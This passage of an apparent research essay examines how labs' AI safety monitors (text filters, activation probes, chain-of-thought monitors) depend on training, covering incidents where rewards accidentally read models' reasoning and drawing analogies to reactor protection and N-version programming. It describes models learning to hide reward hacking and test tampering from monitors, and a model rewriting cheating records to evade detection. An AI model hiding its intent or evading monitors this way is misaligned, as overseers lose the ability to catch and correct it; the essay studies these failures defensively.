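| Goodfire's probes on open models | No | Yes | Yes |

A monitor that reads activations required access to the model's weights but not a shared employer, since Goodfire built such monitors without one. Even together, the two were not sufficient. Anthropic had both, and its first Constitutional Classifiers used only text.

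If supporters of mirroring count access to a model's activations as an organizational tie, the hypothesis predicts only that people without this access won't build monitors that read activations, which is obvious. Access also doesn't always require a tie, since people can download an open model without coordinating with its developer.

Goodfire's work is only a partial counterexample, because a probe for a downloaded model doesn't have to stay accurate through a series of updates.

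Anthropic's production system checks all traffic with a probe and uses a text classifier only on the small share that looks suspicious. Google's researchers tested a similar arrangement, and OpenAI's internal monitoring also runs activation probes before a model-based reviewer. Cost explains this order, since running the cheapest monitor first makes sense if the aim is to save money. Mirroring might predict that these companies would use probes, but it doesn't explain why the probes come first.

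A company may also prefer a monitor that reads only text because one filter can serve many models. Meta could read the activations of its own Llama models, but a probe fitted to one of them would be useless to a customer running a different model. OpenAI released a text filter for other developers' models while using probes on its own models. The mirroring hypothesis also predicts this split, because OpenAI has few ties to those developers, so the example doesn't support one explanation over the other.

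Anthropic's change of approach is more informative. Jerry Wei and Mrinank Sharma worked on both generations of Constitutional Classifiers, and the monitor went from reading only text to relying mainly on a probe. They had the same employer throughout, so a shared employer cannot explain the change. Contact with the people who train Claude may have increased during that time, but no public record shows whether it did. The researchers said they wanted to reduce costs and false refusals and to make the system more robust.

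### A comparison within one lab

The clearest way to separate these explanations would be to vary how much a safety team communicates with the people training the model while keeping everything else the same. Suppose a lab asked two safety teams to monitor the same model and gave both access to its activations, the same computing budget and the same training data. One team would meet every week with the people training the model, while the other would hear about each new version only when it came out.

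If both teams built probes, access and cost would be enough to explain the choice, but if only the first team did, communication would probably matter. The lab could also give each team enough free computing to run a text classifier on all traffic. A team that then stopped using its probe must have chosen it mainly to save money. Asking the teams to cover five different models instead of one would show whether the need for a reusable filter leads teams to choose monitors that read text.

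The lab should continue the experiment through several model updates, because a team without a channel might build a good probe and then fail to maintain it. For each update, the lab could record how much detection fell, how long the team took to notice and how long the repair took. These records would test the normative claim that unmirrored systems perform badly, which a one-time survey of who uses probes cannot do.

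A lab is unlikely to isolate a safety team just for an experiment. It would be easier to study the monitors the lab already has, recording what each one reads, how much traffic it handles, how many models it serves and how often its builders talk to the people who train those models. The mirroring hypothesis would be supported if, among monitors with similar traffic and similar numbers of models, those whose builders talked to the training teams more often were more likely to read activations.

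Reorganizations could provide another comparison. OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research changed reporting lines without necessarily changing who could read the models' activations. Greater use of probes after a reorganization would be only weak evidence for mirroring, because labs have another reason to adopt them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic expects monitors that read text to become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Labs would then turn to activations even if their teams communicated no more than before.

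### A text filter still depends on the model

A text filter has interface isolation. But like a chain-of-thought monitor, it may lack change isolation, because the model writes much of the text the filter reads.

Alfano and colleagues measured detection separately for what users asked and what the model did in response. All three text monitors were much worse at judging the model's side of the conversation:

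| Monitor | Harmful requests detected | Harmful assistance detected |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Beam | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| Kimi K3 reading text | 84.9% | 67.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash reading text | 80.4% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reading text | 81.3% | 39.4% |

These text monitors were therefore weakest on the part of the conversation that a capability team changes when it trains a new version. The model's actions may be harder to judge than a user's request because they include long runs of commands and reasoning. The figures do not prove that training would widen the gap, but given these figures, a change in how the model writes could substantially affect what a text monitor catches.

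The Gemini tests show that a text monitor can fail when the text changes, even if its interface stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.4 percent of short harmful prompts and 55.4 percent of long ones, though it received both as ordinary text. If a capability team trained a model to accept much longer prompts and users began sending them, a safety team relying on Flash Lite could lose much of its protection without anyone changing the monitor. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash handled long prompts well, so not all text monitors have this weakness.

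Anthropic had a similar problem with its first classifiers. The classifier for answers couldn't see the prompt, and some harmful answers looked harmless without it. The interface worked as designed, but the design left out information the classifier needed. Anthropic fixed this with a single classifier that read both sides of the conversation but none of Claude's activations. A text-only monitor can therefore improve a lot if its builders learn what information it is missing.

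None of this is a direct test of change isolation. The Gemini researchers changed the prompts, not the model behind the monitor. Anthropic changed its monitor at every step of its comparison and the guarded model at two steps. To test change isolation directly, researchers would run the same text filter on the outputs of several successive versions of a model and measure how detection and false alarms varied. They would need to give every version the same requests, since users might change their behavior when a new version appeared.

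Activation probes are even less isolated from model changes than text filters, but some of their failures are easier to notice. If a new model has a different number of activations per layer, the old probe won't run, and the safety team has to fit another one. After a smaller update that doesn't change the architecture, the old probe and the old text filter will both keep producing scores, even if they are no longer accurate.

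## How training changes reached chain-of-thought monitors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

A text filter can lose accuracy when training changes how a model writes. A chain-of-thought monitor is more vulnerable to training changes, because they can also affect whether the model writes down its reasoning. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally taken a model's chain of thought into account when scoring it in some of their training.

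The mirroring hypothesis predicts cases in which a change to training weakens a monitor without the monitor's builders knowing. These are the closest public examples, but they fit the prediction only partly. Anthropic and OpenAI each trained several models before noticing the problem, but only Google measured clear damage. Only one incident, an older one at Anthropic, has a public explanation that involves communication.

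### How a reward can teach a model to leave things out

Monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A model that edits a test file may be repairing a faulty test or making sure a broken program passes. The edit can look much the same in both cases, but the chain of thought often gives the reason.

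It stops giving the reason if the model earns more by leaving it out. Suppose a model can repair a program honestly, which passes the tests 40 percent of the time, or tamper with the tests, which always works. It earns 1 point for passing. The developers then add a monitor that takes away 1 point whenever the chain of thought mentions tampering. The average rewards are:

| What the model does | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
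|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tampers and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Training gives the model no reason to hide tampering until the penalty is added, which makes silent tampering the behavior with the highest reward. Because the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well, the model can learn to leave tampering out of its written reasoning without ever planning to deceive anyone. The penalty would work better if the model had to reason in writing before tampering, but disabling a test takes very little reasoning.

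OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) was the first paper to demonstrate this in a leading company's models. The researchers used one language model to monitor another's chain of thought and found that it could detect misbehavior such as subverting the tests in coding tasks. When they then penalized the monitored model for "bad thoughts" during training, it hid its intent and continued most of the misbehavior. In the six-part matrix, the monitor had become part of the loop in which the parts affect one another.

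Researchers then began to measure the problem. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed a score for how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, and a broad set of tests for calculating it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of whether models can control what their reasoning contains. Leading models did poorly, which is reassuring because a model that can't control its chain of thought will have difficulty hiding information from a monitor that reads it.

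That reassurance depends on what happens in training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of how much feedback from a monitor helps a model evade it. Anthropic took records of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released to a small group of customers, to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to notice. With one attempt, the model reduced detection by between 1 and 60 percent, but the monitor still caught every type of cheating often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, it got about 40 percent of the types below that threshold, without having been trained to do so. Reinforcement learning gives a model far more than ten rounds, so it matters a great deal whether the reward can depend on the model's reasoning.

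### Anthropic: about 8 percent of training episodes

Anthropic states in its risk report that its practice is not to train its models against monitors that read the chain of thought or activations. It also disclosed there that a technical error gave reward code access to Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8 percent of the model's reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). In some of these episodes, the code passed the reasoning to a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems.

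The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted through the training of at least three models. Anthropic had evaluated its training environments, each of which combines a task with the code that runs and scores it, before using them. It checked for ways to cheat and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its reward, and found numerous problems. But an environment with a sound task and a sensible reward can still pass text to the reward code that the code should not receive.

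Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one encouraging test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so its choice of words did not carry hidden useful information. A less encouraging result came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor detecting it. In cases with a long chain of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with about 0 percent for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the ability to control a chain of thought.

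The error may have contributed to that increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors. Opus 4.6, the model immediately before it, had the same error, so comparing the two cannot isolate the error's effect. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested a more promising approach, comparing the model's control over its reasoning on the affected kinds of task with its control on software engineering.

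Decisions about how to train one model can also affect later models through their training data. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from transcripts of still earlier ones. Some of the oldest were trained with an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Someone building a monitor for Mythos Preview would therefore need to know about choices other people made several models ago, so talking to the current training team might not be enough.

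### Two earlier incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic had made a similar error before the 8 percent one. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned, lists two other errors in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the first, a technical error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward in less than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should then have changed its process to avoid exposing the chain of thought to the reward again.

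The other incident concerned Claude Opus 4, an older model. Redwood calls it a "miscommunication" in a heading and credits Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with clearing it up. In the text, however, Redwood attributes the exposure to unclear priorities about whether Anthropic wanted to avoid training on the chain of thought.

The incident would be a clear example of what the mirroring hypothesis predicts if the safety team had decided to keep the reasoning out of the reward calculation and nobody had told the people who wrote the reward code. Redwood's account better fits a company that had not made that decision, and so had nothing to communicate. However, a lack of communication can also be the reason a company has not settled its priorities.

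Anthropic also had less reason than some companies to protect the chain of thought. It wrote in its risk report that monitoring a model's reasoning does not reliably detect whether the model is attempting something harmful. Redwood accepts that preserving this monitoring was not a top priority for Anthropic, and does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about what happens when a lab depends heavily on a monitor and fails to tell the training team about it.

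### OpenAI: a scan of past training runs

When Redwood Research wrote about Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its training from affecting the chain of thought, and said it had heard that people there were putting a lot of effort into this. OpenAI then found that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that OpenAI had built a system to detect chain-of-thought grading automatically and used it to scan earlier training runs. In several runs, language models that scored the attempts had been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

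This bears on communication because, if Redwood's information was right, some OpenAI staff knew about the danger and were working to prevent it, yet the mistake still reached released models until software checked for it.

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done much harm. Its main evidence was that letting a grader read the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that the monitorability score of Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

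Redwood mostly agreed. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. Its remaining doubt is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect.

The test of the graders could have missed a small effect. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not. These two groups agreed with each other about as often as two groups that could not read the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. If differently worded instructions already cause disagreement in, say, 3 percent of cases, the test would not detect a further 1 percent caused by reading the reasoning.

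Redwood gives a hypothetical example in which the model wrote that it wanted power for itself in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases. The grader would then have lowered the score in 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015 of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which would be right for 1 percent of the affected attempts.) The model might learn to stop writing about such goals without otherwise changing its reasoning. The monitorability score would not change, but the developers would lose a warning they would very much want to see.

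Even a tiny share can matter if the training is large enough. OpenAI has not disclosed how many tokens the training involved, which is commercially sensitive, but Redwood guesses it might have been ten trillion. The affected grader would then have scored 150 billion tokens, and an effect in 1 percent of those would cover 1.5 billion. Redwood thinks this could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitoring degrades.

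OpenAI's best reply is a set of experiments in which it deliberately let the reward depend on the chain of thought. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading of any released model, and they did not produce the changes in reasoning the researchers were looking for. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear faster. Redwood put the chance that the accidental grading suppressed such mentions at perhaps 3 percent, and thought that even then the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging.

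Redwood's judgment also depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood describes the evidence as very reasonable on charitable assumptions, but "absolutely not convincing" to anyone who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively. A safety team would face similar uncertainty if it received only the capability team's conclusions.

### Google: fewer mentions and more shortcuts

Google's disclosure contains the clearest evidence of damage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. The run was small and did not produce Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model.

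During this training, words associated with reward hacking (gaming a task instead of doing it properly) became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of the model's hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

These figures give a rough estimate of what a monitor would have missed. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking-related words would therefore have come from the model writing less about hacks it still acknowledged. A monitor that counted these words would have reported a large improvement even though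 the model was hacking more.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the reward. The fall was therefore probably caused by the penalty rather than by training in general. However, this comparison covers only two runs, and Google does not say they were otherwise identical. OpenAI's nearest equivalent was retraining GPT-5.4 Instant, which showed no effect on that model's monitorability score.

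Google's result may not apply equally to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released. Google's run, like OpenAI's 2025 experiment, penalized the behavior that the reasoning described. When a grader happens to see the chain of thought while judging a spreadsheet, the reasoning may have little influence on the score. The size of the training effect depends on how often the grader sees the reasoning and how strongly the score responds to it.

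Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on the test of how well a model controls its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist, and the cause is unknown. The people who trained the model could not have warned even a safety team they talked to regularly, because they had no way to know about this property.

### Did missing communication cause the errors?

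None of the incidents is a confirmed case of a training change that weakened a monitor because the two teams had not communicated.

| Incident | Extent | Effect on monitoring | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | Not known | Unclear priorities, according to Redwood |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | Less than 0.01% of samples | Not known | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, with the same error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | Not known | Technical error |
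| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts | No clear loss | Accidental access by a grader |
| Google's small training run | A single run | Many more hacks went unmentioned | Accidental penalty |

The phrase "technical error" does not explain how the error came about. For the error that affected Mythos Preview, Redwood suggests that many groups may have been building training environments in parallel, each able to expose the chain of thought by mistake, with nobody responsible for preventing this. Redwood said it was about to "wildly speculate", and nothing Anthropic has published confirms its explanation. The affected episodes came from three distinct kinds of task, which is consistent with that explanation but would also fit a single fault in software that those tasks shared.

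If Redwood is right, the organization lacked a group to enforce a rule that applied to every team building environments, rather than simply lacking a tie between a safety team and a capability team. On the jet engine, the six integration teams had that sort of responsibility for the whole product. The teams building environments had little need to talk to each other, because an office task and a physics problem have little in common. Conway's law barely applies here, because it concerns connections between pairs of parts.

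"Lack of communication" also poorly describes cases in which nobody knew about the problem. The engineers who wrote the faulty code presumably did not know that it exposed the reasoning, or they would have fixed it. They could have met the safety team every week without mentioning it. Regular contact might have helped by making the engineers more alert to the danger or by giving someone on the safety team a reason to read the code, but the published accounts do not show whether the teams had such contact.

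The incidents do support a weaker version of the argument, that declaring a dependency gives limited protection unless somebody checks that the parts still conform to it. The companies had declared the dependency, since at least Anthropic had a stated practice against training on the chain of thought and OpenAI's staff had published research on the danger. The code then broke the rule without anyone noticing.

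### Automated checks and the people who design them

The remedies Redwood suggests mostly involve inspecting the training process. The simplest is to have a person check 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code or grader receives for reasoning that should not be there. If 8 percent of examples contain it, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99.9 percent. If an error affects only one example in 10,000, the chance falls to about 1 percent, and a lab would need to check about 30,000 examples to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

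Rare errors therefore need an automated test. Redwood proposes one that takes a record of an attempt, changes only the chain of thought, and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the chain of thought must be affecting it. The test is useful when many groups write their own reward code, because nobody has to understand that code to run it.

Redwood estimates that noticing the 8 percent error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of one person's time, and that building a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' estimates, made in hindsight. Even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost little compared with training a leading model.

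OpenAI's scan is the clearest example of such a remedy in use, and Redwood thinks it may reliably solve this particular problem at OpenAI. The scan works without the people who write the graders talking to the people who build the monitors. They coordinate through a visible artifact, as open-source developers do through shared code. Whoever runs the scan must have access to the training runs, just as open-source developers must have access to the code.

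Setting up a check still requires communication. Redwood's 100-example inspection would have worked only if someone had clearly told the inspector that the reward was not supposed to depend on the chain of thought. After the confusion over Opus 4, that could not be assumed at Anthropic. An automated scan also checks only for problems its builders anticipated. If a new training method let the reasoning influence the reward by another route, the scan might miss it, much as Kasper's engineers misjudged a new kind of machine by the standards of the old one.

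Some of the remedies created new channels, but mostly between the companies and outsiders. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings, discussed them in detail and added information that Redwood said it needed. METR helped clarify what had happened with Opus 4. Separately, OpenAI released datasets and code for its monitorability tests and added results for several older models to the safety documents it had already published. Other developers can now run the same tests, and any safety team can compare a new model with earlier ones. None of the three companies has announced a new channel between its safety and capability teams in response to these errors.

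Automated checks suit this kind of fault because an engineer can find and correct faulty reward code. But Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because other influences on a model's reasoning may matter more. One is learning from the transcripts of earlier models, as Mythos Preview did. Another is spillover, in which rewarding certain kinds of answer also changes the reasoning, even though the reasoning itself is not graded. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models mainly because of influences like these. Claude sometimes does its thinking in its answer and does not distinguish strongly between the two, so training on the answer also shapes the thinking.

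### Pretraining and reasoning that the model never writes

The most serious threat to chain-of-thought monitors may come from changes that no one regards as errors. In November 2026, Jeffrey Wang and other researchers at OpenAI studied how each stage of development affects a model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning and its ability to control what its reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. But a model that can solve problems without written reasoning gives a monitor less to read, and one that controls its reasoning can make what it does write less informative.

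The first property depends on pretraining. The researchers compared it with perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens in which the model gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. OpenAI's researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve models' control over their chain of thought. The researchers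 concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The March result was reassuring because it showed that models still had little control over their reasoning, but ordinary training can weaken that limitation.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and describes the correlation as strong. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends its internal numbers through the same layers more than once. Such a model can take more steps before it writes anything. In September 2026 Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers thought Astra reasoned less in visible text than earlier models.

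A scan for errors would not flag a change that lowers perplexity, because lowering perplexity is the capability team's job. The monitor's hidden dependency on how the model reasons would exist regardless of how the company arranged its teams.

Better communication would help the safety team prepare. If the team knew that a new base model had much lower perplexity or a looped design, it could test for unwritten reasoning early and put more effort into activation probes. But someone would still have to set priorities by deciding whether to accept a less capable model to keep its reasoning visible.

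OpenAI's leaders almost certainly knew about the issue. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, helped supervise the November study and was an author of *Monitoring Monitorability*, as was Mia Glaese, who now runs safety. Both Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put their names to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in 2025. Constantin points out that this paper asked developers to report the kind of decline researchers later saw in Astra. Senior leaders directing model development were therefore also involved in monitoring research, but this did not prevent the decline. Their involvement may have helped OpenAI understand the causes, since the November study needed detailed information about pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning.

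Further training may repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an additional stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. They measure this with mutual information, which here is the amount by which reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a reader thinks two answers are equally likely before seeing the reasoning and knows the answer afterward, the reasoning has supplied one bit of information.

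The method improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been made harder to monitor. The method does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy a particular monitor. However, the three models were purpose-built test cases, and a model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning might learn to write an informative summary of a conclusion it reached silently.

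Using the method at a lab would require a close tie between the two teams, because the capability team would have to add a training stage for the sake of a monitor it does not run. The stage is also a form of chain-of-thought grading, since its reward depends on the model's written reasoning. A scan like OpenAI's could flag it as a mistake unless someone had told the people running the scan that this dependence was intentional.

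## Monitors kept separate on purpose, and separate teams that made the same mistakes

A text-only monitor may come from teams that never spoke, or from teams that worked closely together and decided that separation was safer. Designers of nuclear power plants, for example, deliberately keep the equipment that protects a reactor apart from the equipment that runs it, and they need to know a lot about both to do so.

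Even a carefully separated monitor may fail on the same cases as the model, because people who never communicate can still misunderstand a problem in the same way.

### Separating a reactor's protection from its controls

A reactor's control systems keep it running normally, for example by adjusting its power or the flow of water. Its protection system shuts the reactor down when it detects dangerous conditions, much like a safety monitor that can stop a model.

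US General Design Criterion 24, "Separation of Protection and Control Systems", requires the protection system to keep meeting its reliability and backup requirements if any single part of the control system fails. It must also do so if a part that both systems share fails or workers take it out of service. Designers must limit the connections between the systems so that safety does not suffer significantly. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, still listed the criterion in August 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules the next month, which would also apply to existing plants.

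A protection system typically has several channels, each with its own sensors, wiring and power supply, and it shuts the reactor down when enough channels detect a problem. The rule allows the control system to use readings from a protection sensor, but only through a device that stops electrical faults from traveling back to the protection system.

When a reactor's control and protection systems share a sensor, one fault can both create a danger and make it harder to detect. Suppose three sensors measure the water level in equipment that cools the reactor, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when two of them read low. The control system uses the first sensor to decide how much water to pump in. If that sensor sticks at a high reading, the control system pumps in less water and the real level falls, with only two working sensors left to detect it. If one of those also fails,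 only one can read low, and the reactor keeps running. A fourth sensor would solve the problem, because two would still work after both failures.

NRC regulations incorporate engineering standards that require designers to look for single failures of this kind. Designers can't find one by studying the protection system alone, because the danger comes from what the control system does with the reading. They also need to know which accidents are possible and how quickly each would develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* describes the design processes for a plant's control and protection systems as interdependent, and calls for specialists in human factors and computer security to contribute to them. The mirroring here is only partial, because the equipment is separate but the people designing it share knowledge.

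The decision to separate systems also depends on the risk. According to NRC guidance, most facilities that do not generate power, such as research reactors, can be safe enough without separating the protection system from other subsystems. If a research reactor combines these systems and a power plant separates them, the likely reason is the difference in danger, so the designs are weak evidence of how well either group of engineers communicated.

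The comparison with AI is limited because engineers understand the physics of a reactor well enough to list the accidents a protection system must handle, and a plant's design changes slowly. A safety team has no comparable list for a language model, so it is more likely to overlook a latent dependency when deciding what to separate.

### Independent assessors with access to everyone

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, requires a different kind of independence, in which someone other than the builders assesses whether the system is safe enough. The greater the risk, the more independent the assessor must be. An independent person may be enough at the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, while the highest requires an independent organization.

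The standard also requires that assessors have access to the people who worked on the system and to all relevant information and equipment. So at the higher levels, it removes one organizational tie, the shared manager or employer, but requires another, communication. A safety team organized this way would not answer to the head of the capability team but could read the training code and question anyone who trained the model. Requiring access does not ensure that assessors use it well.

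These examples suggest that looking for a written analysis is a better way to find out why a monitor is isolated than examining the monitor itself. If a lab deliberately separated the monitor from the model, someone should have recorded the reasons and the ways the model could still affect the monitor. Anthropic, for instance, has published technical reasons for not building its safeguard into Claude. If no such analysis exists, a lack of communication becomes a more plausible explanation.

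### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Separate equipment can still fail together if every copy has the same design fault. The IAEA warns that these common cause failures can have unacceptable consequences in digital protection systems, and nuclear plants often add a backup system of a different design. Software engineers tried a similar idea called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a computer takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing flaps. Swedish railways also used two programs for signaling, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

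If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs do fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked their results against a trusted reference program.

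The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of cases. To work out how often two or more should fail on the same case by chance, let *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>27</sub> be the programs' individual failure rates. If failures are independent, the probability that none fails is:

*P*<sub>0</sub> = (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>27</sub>)

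The probability that exactly one fails is:

*P*<sub>1</sub> = *P*<sub>0</sub> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *p*<sub>27</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>27</sub>)]

The probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed, this comes to about 126 cases in a million. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

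About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. In one example, students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 degrees, when that point is at the end, or 180 degrees, when it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, because the specification was clear about this case.

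Contact between the students cannot easily explain these results, since the shared failures involved programs from both universities. The students worked separately on the same problem and found the same parts difficult.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students argued that the results reflected a careless development process. They said the problem was too small, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a later UCLA experiment in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical.

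In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers did not test whether failures were independent. Their 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programs less room to differ.

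A later experiment led by NASA makes the argument about process hard to sustain. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes how programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the experiment. The failures were again not independent.

The criticism about size is stronger. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this particular problem, not that N-version programming was useless. In their own figures, single programs failed on an average of about 700 cases in a million, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40.

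### What a second checker adds

A simple calculation shows how much shared mistakes can matter for monitors. Suppose a lab uses two monitors that each miss 10 percent of a model's harmful actions, and it stops an action if either monitor flags it. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first monitor misses 100. If the second monitor's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of these, and ten get past both.

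Now suppose the misses are correlated. The correlation, φ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two monitors miss exactly the same actions. If each monitor misses a share *p* of harmful actions, the share that both miss is *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, out of 1,000 | Extra actions the second monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
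| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.39 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.39, the second monitor is still worth having, but more than four times as many harmful actions get past both as would if the misses were independent. This ratio is much higher for very reliable monitors. If each misses one harmful action in a thousand, both will miss about 391 in a million at this correlation, compared with one in a million if their misses were independent.

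Independence is also hardest to check when reliability must be very high, because joint failures should be so rare that testing would take far too long. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical software needs.

A correlation of 0.39 is realistic for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found this average among nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation among *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

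*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

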